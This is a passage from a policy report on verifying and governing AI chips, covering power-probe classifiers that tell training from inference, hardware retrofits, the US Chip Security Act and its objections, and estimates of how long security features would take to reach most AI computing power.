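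It identified the correct category 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The result doesn't depend on expensive, very fast sensors. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 per second, 1/256 of the original rate, accuracy fell only to about 95%. At two bytes per sample, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce under 8 gigabytes per second, compared with about 2 terabytes at the full rate.

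If the 3% error rate held in a data centre with 100,000 chips, each round of recordings would put about 3,000 of them in the wrong category. Inspectors could repeat the measurement to remove random errors, but they would still misclassify a job whose power pattern always resembles a different kind of work. The classifier would therefore be more useful for choosing which servers to investigate than for proving a violation.

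Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference, using four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after training it on the other three. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three strategies, but only 48–88% of the time for the hardest. An extra rule raised detection for the hardest strategy to at least 98%. The researchers designed the rule with that strategy in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would detect a strategy nobody had thought of. The rule also caused some additional false alarms on recordings not used to set its threshold.

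Disguising the training cut its speed by 28% to 69% in the examples for which the paper gives figures, so the same training would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. That would discourage a company under commercial pressure, but it is far below the hundredfold increase that the MIRI researchers wanted for treaties between states. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their four strategies as a limited set and expect that better ones may exist.

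An earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, which Gargiulo and Kulp use for comparison, used power, temperature and other readings from Nvidia's software to classify jobs. It averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, but 42.6% on the hardest. Those readings require no new equipment, but the owner could forge them, as with the performance counters, or replay old ones from a permitted job. Readings from an inspector's probe are much harder to fake, because the owner has to change how the chip works.

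The H200 study is an encouraging first test with a narrow scope. Gargiulo and Kulp used one card, so they don't know whether a classifier trained on it would work on others. Their inference recordings show models reading text but not writing it, and writing is most of what a chatbot does when it gives a long answer. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a large model might take longer than five seconds per update. Every job ran continuously, whereas chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for data from each other, which would change the pattern.

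The H200 NVL in the study is a plug-in card with its own power cable, which makes the current easy to measure. Servers with eight GPUs usually mount them on a shared board, so an inspector would need another place to put the probe. The probe would also need protection from an owner who might move it or interfere with its signal. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

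Owners have good reason to be wary of such probes, because other researchers have used physical side channels to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and to reconstruct users' text from certain models. A device that lets an inspector recognise training might also help the inspector's government steal the model. Since the classifier works almost as well at low sampling rates, the parties could agree on a slower sensor, which would probably reveal less. Someone would have to test how much it still revealed before a developer could safely accept it.

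### Which retrofits need consent or inspectors?

All of these options need the owner's cooperation at the start, but they differ in how long the cooperation has to last.

| Retrofit | What the owner has to allow | Inspectors on site | If the owner stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Installation and a network connection | No | Reports stop |
| Location check in firmware | Installation and a network connection | No | Answers stop, but the chip keeps working |
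| Licence check in firmware | Installation | No | The chip stops when its licences run out |
| Seals or enclosures | Fitting and repeat visits | Yes, periodically | Nobody checks the seals |
| Cameras | Fitting and access to recordings | For fitting and maintenance | The recordings stop |
| Network taps or trusted cards | A short stoppage and repeat visits | For fitting and periodic checks | The owner can remove them |
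| Power probes | Access to the server's power supply | Probably continuously | The readings stop |

Only the licence check can keep restraining the owner after the owner stops cooperating. Once a chip has installed the new firmware and blocked the old versions, the owner can't restore them without finding a flaw or attacking the hardware. A government that wanted this protection would have to get the firmware installed while the owner still had something to gain from agreeing. The owner might demand a lot in return for accepting an update that would be so hard to remove.

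The other options can warn a regulator that something has changed. Such warnings are useful at a declared data centre, where a missing report or a locked door can lead to an investigation, a fine or an end to further chip sales. They don't help with a smuggled server in an unknown building.

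## What would US law require, and why do chipmakers and buyers object?

Owners who intend to cheat won't volunteer for a location check, so a government that wants one has to make it a condition of getting the chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Department of Commerce to do this for exported AI chips by requiring a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to tell whether the chips have gone to China or another restricted country.

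The Act is close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, but Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes. If so, the closest guide to it is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that the Act's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered for the defence bill in June.

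### Which chips and which checks?

The Act covers the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which include the H100, along with similar products. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything the maker doesn't design or market for data centres. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad is covered only if it moves or changes hands. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and a smuggler who bought some there and shipped them out illegally would be unlikely to add a location check.

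Huizenga's June text gives Commerce four kinds of mechanism to choose from:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- **Company certifications.** A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. A US company also has to show that it keeps secure control of them, from operation and repair to disposal.
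- **Location pings.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server through secure software or firmware, as in the delay-based check described earlier.
- **Other methods.** Commerce can accept anything that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

In the Act's text, "attestations" are company certifications, in which a company gives its word about its chips, not the signed statements that chips produce. An exporter could satisfy the Act with certifications or audits, without using any hardware-enabled mechanism. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept certifications from a large American cloud company in Germany but require pings from an unknown buyer in Malaysia.

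Audits would be a weak choice for checking an unknown buyer. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill specifies only "periodic" audits. If inspectors announce their visits, a cheater has time to move the evidence. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random or short-notice visits.

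The text also says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The first exclusion would cover both an operating licence and the region locking described earlier. But the wording does not ban Commerce from requiring kill switches, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so the Act gives foreign buyers no legal guarantee against a kill switch.

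### What would companies have to report?

The duty to report has changed twice. The original House bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required companies with an export licence to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Because the duty depended on what a company learned, one that avoided finding out would have had little to report.

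The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 closed this loophole. In the passage that Rehman quotes, companies would have to tell BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would therefore have to report a chip that stops responding, even if nobody knows where it is. This suits a location ping, which can show that a chip is outside China but can't prove that it is inside.

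Huizenga's June text keeps the stronger duty but makes it optional, saying that Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement where the March version said "includes". Without compulsory reports, BIS would have to ask each company whether its checks had failed, so this wording is one of the more important things to check in the final text.

Commerce could also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. It could require designers, sellers, shippers and others in the supply chain to provide this information. The record would be the central registry that IAPS recommended for following up missing reports, but keeping it would also be optional. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Any violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export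 Control Reform Act of 2018, with the same penalties.

### The deadlines

The committee version gives Commerce much more time than the original bill did.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Reports of diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
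| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce found them appropriate, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |
| Latest date for stronger mechanisms from the first assessment | About 3 years after enactment | About 4 years |

If President Trump signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could move faster than these deadlines, or decide never to require the stronger mechanisms. The June text would require three more annual assessments after the first, so an improvement that Commerce first identified in the last one could take until about 2033.

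Huizenga's June text adds two earlier steps. Commerce must send Congress a report within 210 days recommending mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and publish draft regulations within 270 days. The first requirement then applies only as far as it is consistent with those recommendations, whereas the March version applied it "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could therefore keep the rule light by recommending little.

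Rehman suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the longer deadlines. That is plausible, but the change came early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July of that year, changes 180 days to one year. The list of permitted mechanisms and the exclusion of kill switches first appear in the same draft.

### From committee to the defence bill

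The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. Huizenga (2025) drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to add the Act to that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law that way.

The House committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both describe bipartisan support for the bill.

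Pressure for a law increased in November, when Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both then supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Scott first publicly backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

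The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, which a location check can't detect. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for the last half-century, so the Act's prospects are good. But Eastland notes that administrations often lobby for final changes at this stage, and that in 2025 a White House-backed campaign by Nvidia got a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package.

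### Is the requirement feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had said since its introduction that the technology already existed.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately agreed with the sponsors, responding in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He told MIT Technology Review that they never put anything in writing, according to a Spanish-language account of its report by the news site Infobae. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. One legislator's memory of private discussions is weak evidence by itself, especially when he is promoting the bill.

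Better evidence has since come from engineers and Nvidia, and it is now hard to argue that locating honest customers' chips is infeasible. Signed, timed pings worked in a demonstration on H100s, and on 30 November Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds. Eastland reports that the company promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing. The checks are still "untested" against an owner trying to defeat them, and the Act would put them into use before anyone had that evidence.

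The text would let a company use audits or certifications if pings didn't work, but the industry also objects as if it required a single technology. Audits and certifications may cost more than pings. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found pings to be the cheapest option in September 2026, and that MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade.

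The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include many overseas inspectors, so if a rule relied on audits, companies would probably have to arrange and pay for them.

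The office also expected the Act's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which it would have to flag a large burden. But this estimate covers only what companies that don't need an export licence would spend on supplying information. Under US budget rules, a condition for getting a licence isn't a mandate, so the estimate leaves out what Nvidia and other exporters would spend on the mechanisms.

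### The Clipper chip and new security holes

A second objection is that any feature that lets outsiders check a chip gives attackers another way in. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared proposals for kill switches and back doors to the Clipper chip.

The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. It split a copy of each chip's key between two government agencies, so that police with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the government's access and still use the encryption. Few customers wanted a phone if the government held a copy of its key, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

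The Clipper chip is a good argument against a licensing system with a single central key, but not against the location checks that the Act lists. An operating licence is like Clipper in that every chip depends on a key that an outsider holds. A location ping doesn't give anyone a copy of the chip's secret key, or any way to read the owner's data or control the chip.

Location checks still add some risk, because an attacker might exploit a flaw in the code that answers outside messages. Huizenga's June text says the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the July 2025 draft, lets Commerce accept a small risk, which is probably unavoidable because any new code can contain flaws. For the stronger mechanisms, Commerce also has to analyse whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities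 and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale.

### Privacy and workload reporting

Customers are more likely to object to a chip that reports what they are computing than to one that reports which country it is in. The original bill gave them some reason for concern, because it required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Neither phrase appears in the June 2026 text, but Commerce may still examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A later administration could use that clause to return to workload checks.

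The registry is a more immediate privacy problem. A list of every exported AI chip, with its location and user, would show Washington how much computing power each foreign company had and where. That could reveal a company's plans to expand, or the size of a foreign government's military or intelligence data centre.

Huizenga's text applies the confidentiality rules of the 2018 export-control law, which generally protect companies' information from public release but don't stop the US government from using it. The text also tells Commerce to explain how its regulations would work in countries with data-protection laws or rules against sending data abroad, and to be flexible where those laws require it. It doesn't say what happens if a country forbids the reports altogether. A count by a local auditor might satisfy both governments, since it could confirm that the chips were present without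 continuously sending data to the United States.

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Chipmakers also worry that foreign customers will avoid products with built-in US checks and buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, or another supplier outside US control. The United States would then lose sales and know less about where the world's computing power is.

Other restrictions have already eliminated most of the sales in China that a location check could put at risk. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The objection matters more in places such as the Gulf states and Southeast Asia, where buyers may be able to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

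The sponsors think checks could increase sales to some of these places. If Commerce could confirm where chips were, it could more safely approve larger shipments to countries it now treats with suspicion. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but it wouldn't have to relax any. A buyer would bear the cost of the checks with no guarantee of easier access.

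If sales did suffer, Commerce could waive the requirements. It would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers hadn't dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. By the time officials could support these findings, some customers might already have built their data centres around another company's chips.

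It is still unclear how many buyers would switch because of a location check alone, but Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds should provide some evidence. If those companies keep buying its chips, the objection will look much weaker, at least for checks this mild.

### China's suspicions and the fear of American control

Chinese officials have already used the Act to question the safety of American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

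The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and it had a motive to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But Nvidia can't fully prove its denial either, because hidden functions are hard to rule out. Its assurance also covers only its current chips, and foreign buyers have to consider what a future US government might order Nvidia to add.

The Act by itself would let Washington find out where chips abroad were, but not use the required mechanisms to turn them off. Opponents fear that this mild check will lead to a stronger one. The firmware updates that install a location check could later install a licence check, and an owner who has agreed to keep installing updates may find it hard to refuse that one.

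Buyers have limited legal protections. Besides the confidentiality rules, the June text keeps the 2018 law's exemption from the usual procedures for making federal rules and challenging them in court, so a foreign company would have few ways to contest a Commerce decision it thought unfair. Recent events may also make it doubt that officials would keep politics out of enforcement. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring Huang back while one of the company's largest customers was under investigation.

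### Finding a diverted chip without stopping it

If a chip in Malaysia stops responding, the Act can trigger an investigation and the seller may face penalties, but if the chip has gone to Shenzhen, it will keep working there. Since the Act can do nothing to the final user, it relies on making smuggling riskier for the people who buy and resell chips. That could still reduce smuggling considerably, because a reseller who loses one shipment may not get another.

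Foster wants to go further, and Infobae reports that he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The bill's effect would depend on what "connecting" means. To stop a smuggler who kept the chip off the internet, the bill would have to require that the chip not start without a valid licence, as in the offline schemes described earlier.

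Foster's party will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves his chances of getting a hearing. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It would also revive the objections that the Chip Security Act avoids by leaving out kill switches, including the comparison with the Clipper chip. Foster announced the plan while the milder bill was still pending, which makes it harder for Nvidia to persuade foreign buyers that location checks won't lead to further controls.

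## How long before most AI computing power carries the features?

A licence requirement like the one Foster plans would take years after Congress passed it to reach most AI computing power. Engineers would have to build the feature into a new chip design, factories would have to produce that design in volume, and the new chips would then have to supply more computing power than those already in use. Estimates of the total time range from about four to eight years.

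### From research to volume production

A feature built into the silicon goes through seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Engineers look for protection that works on a hot, fast chip | 18 months to 4 years, according to CNAS |
| Specification | A chipmaker or regulator decides what the feature must do and which attacks it must survive | Up to a year for the mild checks in the Chip Security Act |
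| Chip design | Engineers design the circuits, simulate them and lay them out | About 3 years for a major change at Nvidia, including tape-out and testing |
| Tape-out | The finished design goes to the factory, which makes the first samples | Included above |
| Testing | Engineers look for faults, and ideally outsiders attack the samples | Included above |
| Volume production | The new chip takes over from the old one in sales | 3 to 6 months for recent Nvidia generations |
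| Replacement | New chips outgrow the old stock | 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to Petrie and Aarne |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because the stages overlap. CNAS's figure covers all the technical work leading firms would need to do, so it includes some design and testing. The three-year figure is uncertain, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedule and Petrie and Aarne attribute the number only to "some sources".

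Until tape-out, engineers can add a feature by editing the design. After that, changes become much more expensive, because any change to the circuits needs new masks (the patterned plates used to print them) and another round of samples. Testers can't physically attack the chip until the first samples are made, which happens after tape-out. If they then find that a voltage sensor reacts too slowly, the company has to delay the product or sell it with the weakness.

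Nvidia increases production of new chips quickly. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024 and brought in about a third of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025. In the next quarter, they brought in nearly 70% of its revenue from AI computing. The H100 was shipping by October 2022 and was earning much more than the A100 by January 2023.

### Why yearly releases don't mean one-year designs

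Nvidia now releases a new AI chip almost every year, but several of these chips are upgrades to an existing design, so a feature requested this year may not ship next year.

| Chip | First shipped | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | Ampere architecture |
| H100 | October 2022 | Hopper architecture |
| H200 | 2024 | Hopper with more memory |
| B200 | Late 2024 | Blackwell architecture |
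| B300 | Mid-2025 | Upgraded Blackwell |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Rubin architecture |

Nvidia has released new architectures about two years apart, and it starts work on each one before finishing the last. If every product took three years to develop and one came out each year, the company would have three in development at any time.

In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another architecture, Feynman, for 2028. If development takes three years, work on Feynman would have begun in 2025. A decision in early 2027 might still be in time to add something small to Feynman, such as more protected memory for a licence counter, but it would probably be too late to add a security module on which the rest of the chip depended.

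Every chip design has a freeze date, after which engineers stop accepting new features. A feature that misses it has to wait for the next suitable product, about a year if an upgraded version can include it or two years if it needs a new architecture. Meanwhile, the company keeps selling chips without the feature. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, the stock of computing power without the feature will be 2.5 times larger after a one-year delay and more than six times larger after two years.

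A regulator could ask Nvidia to delay the product instead, but the company would resist. Its revenue from AI computing averaged about $12 billion a month between February and October 2025, based on accounts Epoch AI compiled. Nvidia wouldn't lose all of that during a delay, because some customers would buy the older chip or wait. But a three-month delay would still put far more money at risk than the feature is likely to cost.

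### How the overall estimates compare

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a hardware feature to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years from when manufacturers start working on it. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. According to Ansari, the same researchers allow another four years for the chips to become widespread enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

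The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent. Onni Aarne co-wrote both studies, and neither was written with access to a chipmaker's internal schedule, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. The estimates differ mainly at the short end, where Petrie and Aarne allow for a feature simple enough to add to every leading design within a year.

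MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Technicians would then retrofit it to existing chips, which avoids both the chip designer's schedule and the wait for old chips to be replaced. But the paper also says that most of the verification methods it covers still need years of research, and it lists FlexHEG among those on which work has to start early.

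Gabriel Kulp of RAND, though not writing on RAND's behalf, takes a similar position in the workshop paper with O'Gara and colleagues. They argue that research can't wait until a government needs the result, because changes take too long to reach commercial production. They propose developing a set of tools in advance, which governments and AI companies could later choose whether to use.

### CNAS's staged plan

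CNAS proposes introducing protection in stages, so that governments don't have to wait for the strongest version. Each stage would allow chips to go to buyers who were too risky to supply under the previous one.

Chipmakers would first use a firmware update to put an early operating licence on exported chips, and would link it to the terms of the export licence. CNAS suggests starting with shipments that the US government already plans to allow to places with a high risk of smuggling. The operating licence would be an extra precaution on those sales, so a flaw in it would leave the government no worse off.

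**Tamper evidence next.** CNAS considers this relatively feasible and thinks it could be enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally.

**Stronger protection in later generations.** Chipmakers would keep making the hardware harder to tamper with until inspections became less necessary. This stage depends most on the slow schedule of chip design, because the sensors and the circuits that respond to them have to be in the chip's design before tape-out.

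The Commerce Department would decide when a product was ready for riskier buyers by tying export licences to the security features on each device. A chip with only a firmware check might qualify for export to one country, while export to another would require tamper evidence. The US cybersecurity agency would pay people to find flaws. CNAS suggests beginning with a public prize for breaking the security features on chips already on sale. This could start immediately and would test the first stage before anyone relied on it.

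The plan also gives chipmakers a commercial reason to build the features. Under what CNAS calls an advance export market commitment, the government would promise access to certain foreign markets to a company that built a specified set of features. It might agree, for example, not to extend export controls to new countries, or to relax its policy of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money, but a chipmaker would have to trust the promise to last through several years of design work. US rules on chip sales to China have changed repeatedly since 2022, so a company might reasonably doubt that it would.

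University and commercial laboratories outside the chip companies could develop tamper-responsive enclosures while a government standards body wrote common specifications. That would shorten the wait only if the chipmakers shared enough about their future products for the enclosures to fit.

CNAS also recommends putting the security features into chips before governments have agreed on how to use them. A dormant security module could enforce a new rule after a software update, without the chips having to be redesigned and replaced again. Installing the features early is probably the best way to reduce the delay, but it would also add to foreign buyers' fears of American control.

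The plan dates from January 2024. If leading firms had started then, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028, by CNAS's estimate. Nvidia's compulsory monitoring software for foreign neoclouds resembles the first stage, but it reports on chips without licensing them. If firms started afresh in January 2027, they would finish between July 2028 and January 2031.

### How fast new chips outgrow the old ones

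Once chips with the feature are on sale, a simple formula gives their share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose that total computing power is S when the new chips first ship, and that it doubles every T months. After t months, the total is

S × 2^(t/T)

and the amount added since the start is

S × (2^(t/T) − 1).

If a share a of the new computing power carries the feature, the governed share of the total is

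a × (1 − 2^(−t/T)).

Suppose every new chip has the feature and no old chips are retired. If total computing power doubles every 10 months, the governed share would be 57% after one year and 81% after two. If it doubles every 24 months, the share would be 29% after one year and 50% after two. Rapid growth helps a new feature spread because the old chips quickly become a small share of the total.

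Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the latest source on growth, reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. If sales keep doubling at that rate, the total capacity in use will eventually double at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which is a doubling time of about 7.6 months, so nine months is a slightly cautious figure for T.

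Under the formula, the new chips make up half of all computing power after one doubling time, or nine months. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years is much longer because they were estimating when old chips would no longer matter for the most advanced models. They used data on Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the new chips would supply 89% of the total after 2.7 years and 96% after 3.9.

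Blackwell's recent growth supports the shorter time to reach half. By October 2025, about a year after its first shipments, Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell chips and 4 million Hopper chips outside China, according to its chief executive. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Blackwell probably already supplied over half of Nvidia's installed computing power. Epoch AI found that older generations typically took longer to fall below half of the total, doing so about four years after their introduction, or roughly two years after their successors arrived.

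### A timeline from early 2027

Suppose Nvidia and its competitors decided in January 2027 to add a new security module. If design, tape-out and testing took three years, the first chips would ship in January 2030. The table shows the governed share from then on under three assumptions. The middle column uses Nvidia's share of new computing power in late 2025, about 65%.

| Date | All new chips have the module, T = 9 | Only Nvidia's do, T = 9 | All new chips do, T = 24 |
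|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| January 2031 | 60% | 39% | 29% |
| January 2032 | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| January 2033 | 94% | 61% | 65% |

If every maker took part and growth continued at its recent pace, most AI computing power would have the module by October 2030. If only Nvidia took part, this would happen in about August 2031. If every maker took part but growth slowed to one doubling every two years, it would happen in January 2032.

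These dates are slightly early because sales shift gradually from the old chip to the new one. If the new chip's share of sales rose steadily from zero to 100% over six months, it would take about 12 months instead of nine to supply half the total. Buyers also need time to install the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips as delivered when they are ready to install, which may be some time before a data centre switches them on.

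Uncertainty about design time matters more. Petrie and Aarne give a range of one to four years, which means the first chips could ship between January 2028 and January 2031. In the fastest case for growth and participation, most computing power would then have the module between October 2028 and October 2031. The early date is plausible for a modest change to a chip's existing security circuits, but not for a new enclosure that has to survive the heat of an AI chip.

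Growth is also unlikely to continue at this rate until the early 2030s. In January 2026, the combined capacity of the world's AI chips was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Growing 2.5 times a year for four years would make that capacity 39 times larger. Without gains in efficiency, the chips would then need about 390 gigawatts, nearly 80 times as much power as New York City uses. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed would be considerably lower, but Petrie and Aarne also question whether the growth can continue past 2030.

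Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is already slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect customers waiting for Rubin. With slower growth, fewer unprotected chips would accumulate before protected ones arrived, but the unprotected chips would remain a large part of the total for longer.

### Why old chips still matter

Even if governed chips made up 84% of AI computing power, the old chips would still have as much computing power as before, apart from those that had failed or been retired. Their share falls mainly because new chips are added.

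The stock in January 2026 shows how much a small remaining share could do. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of AI trends is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, a fifth of its low-precision peak. The time that 15 million of them would need is

5 × 10^26 / (1.5 × 10^7 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 83,000 seconds,

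or just under a day. Nobody could really use all these chips for one job, since they belong to many companies in many countries. But a single owner can have enough. In June 2025 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could have done the same training in about seven weeks. The roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have taken into China by the end of 2025 could do it in about 22 days if someone managed to connect them efficiently.

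How much the old chips matter depends on what a rule is meant to prevent. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that continued for two years, a leading training run would need 25 times as many operations, and the same 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 24 days to complete it. Old chips therefore become less useful for competing with the most advanced models. They remain just as useful for training a model of a fixed size, and may become more of a threat as algorithms improve.

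Waiting for the old chips to wear out takes years, since Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Sales have grown so fast that most of the stock at any time is young. If the stock doubled every nine months and no chips retired, 84% of it would be less than two years old. The table shows how much of the old computing power would still be working after the new chips arrived, if every chip retired at the same age.

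| Years after new chips first ship | Working life of 3 years | Working life of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 85% |
| 5 | 0% | 61% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

In the timeline above, the last unprotected chips would therefore retire between 2033 and 2036. Actual retirement dates would vary more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years. When a company stops using a chip, it may sell it. Buyers who can't legally obtain newer chips have the strongest reason to keep old ones running.

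Chipmakers also keep selling old designs after the replacement arrives. By April 2025 Nvidia described its move to Blackwell as nearly complete, yet sales of H100s and H200s rose in the following quarter, and the company was still selling them late that year. Export policy can prolong these sales. The January 2026 rule allows licences for China up to the level of the H200, whose architecture dates from 2022. If a similar rule applied in the 2030s, the buyers that export regulators most wanted to check could legally buy older chips without the module. A regulator could prevent this by banning exports of chips without the module after a set date.

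### Chips from other makers

Nvidia alone can't provide the feature worldwide. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists how much computing power each main supplier shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

If all four American companies adopted the module, *a* would be about 0.97, close to the best case in the timeline. If only Nvidia did, the governed share could never rise above about 65%. Google's growth makes this a serious limitation. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's AI chips doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. Google designs these chips itself and has them made through Broadcom, so a module developed for Nvidia's products wouldn't automatically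 work in them.

A rule that applied only to exports would cover much less. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Even if every exported chip complied, the rule would cover no more than about 28% of the total. Chipmakers might still put the module in every chip to avoid producing two designs. It would then be present but inactive in American data centres, and the government would need a separate law to use it there.

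Huawei and other Chinese makers are unlikely to adopt a module controlled by the US government. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 180,000 H100-equivalents of AI computing power in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The amount of new computing power worldwide grew almost as fast, so Huawei's share of it barely changed. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 29,000 H100s. It has reportedly set a target of 500,000 chips for 2026.

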